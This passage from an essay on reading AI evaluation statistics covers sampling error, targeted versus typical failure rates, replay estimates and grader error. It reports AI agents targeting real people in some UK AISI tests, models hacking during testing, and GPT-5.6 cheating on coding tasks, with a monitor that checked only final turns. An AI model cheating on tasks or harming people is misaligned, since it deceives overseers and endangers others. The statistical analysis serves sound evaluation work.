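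The size of the fault may be another reason, although this is an inference. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, a fault in 0.8% of requests could lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 points in each direction, so a drop that small would be indistinguishable from sampling error. A test run during the hour when the fault affected 16% of requests could have scored as much as 13 points lower, but only if it went through the same routing as customers' requests.

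Because of the sticky routing, a test in a single session would probably have reached mostly one kind of server. If Anthropic had used many separate connections and recorded which server answered, it could have compared the servers, and even a fault affecting 0.8% of traffic would have shown up as a low score for one group of them.

### When a search result becomes an ordinary rate

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat failures from a targeted search as typical. One group of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these are "not representative of average production traffic". To estimate more typical rates, it uses the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested. With this method, OpenAI predicts, for example, that about 8.6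 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would violate the harassment policy.

If a model failed 10% of the difficult harassment conversations, quoting that figure as its failure rate in ordinary traffic would overstate the rate by a factor of more than 1,000. The difficult conversations are still better for comparing two models, because both would fail too rarely in ordinary traffic for a small test to tell them apart.

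OpenAI cautions that the automatic labels behind the replayed rate may be imprecise for rare behaviours. Even if every reply were harmless, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 11,600 would produce a rate of 8.6 in 100,000.

OpenAI tests whether the model treats users with typically male names differently from users with typically female names. It chose more than 600 prompts meant to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and it tries to correct for this by dividing the measured bias by 10. This is a rough substitute for weighting each kind of prompt by how often it occurs. If the prompts were 50 times as likely as ordinary ones to reveal bias, the reported figure would be five times too high.

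UK AISI's 10 in 122 could be misread in the same way, as showing that AI agents target real people in 8% of their work. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's objection that the tests took place with reduced safeguards and under conditions that "do not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair objection to using 8% as an everyday rate, but it doesn't show that the everyday rate is low. To show that, someone would have to know how often agents face comparable conditions in real use. If agents faced them in 1 of 100,000 runs, and behaved properly in all other runs, the overall rate would be about 1 in 1.2 million.

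A rate from realistic data can also be hard to apply elsewhere. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* takes a figure of 0.00251 from a chart in OpenAI's system card and describes it as serious misbehaviour in 1 of 400 coding tasks. The figure comes from replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's staff and is separate from the cheating rate that METR left out. Staff often use the model's highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects contribute to the problem, so outside customers might see a lower rate. But OpenAI's monitor checked only the final turn of each replayed session, so the rate for a whole task of many turns could be higher than 1 in 400.
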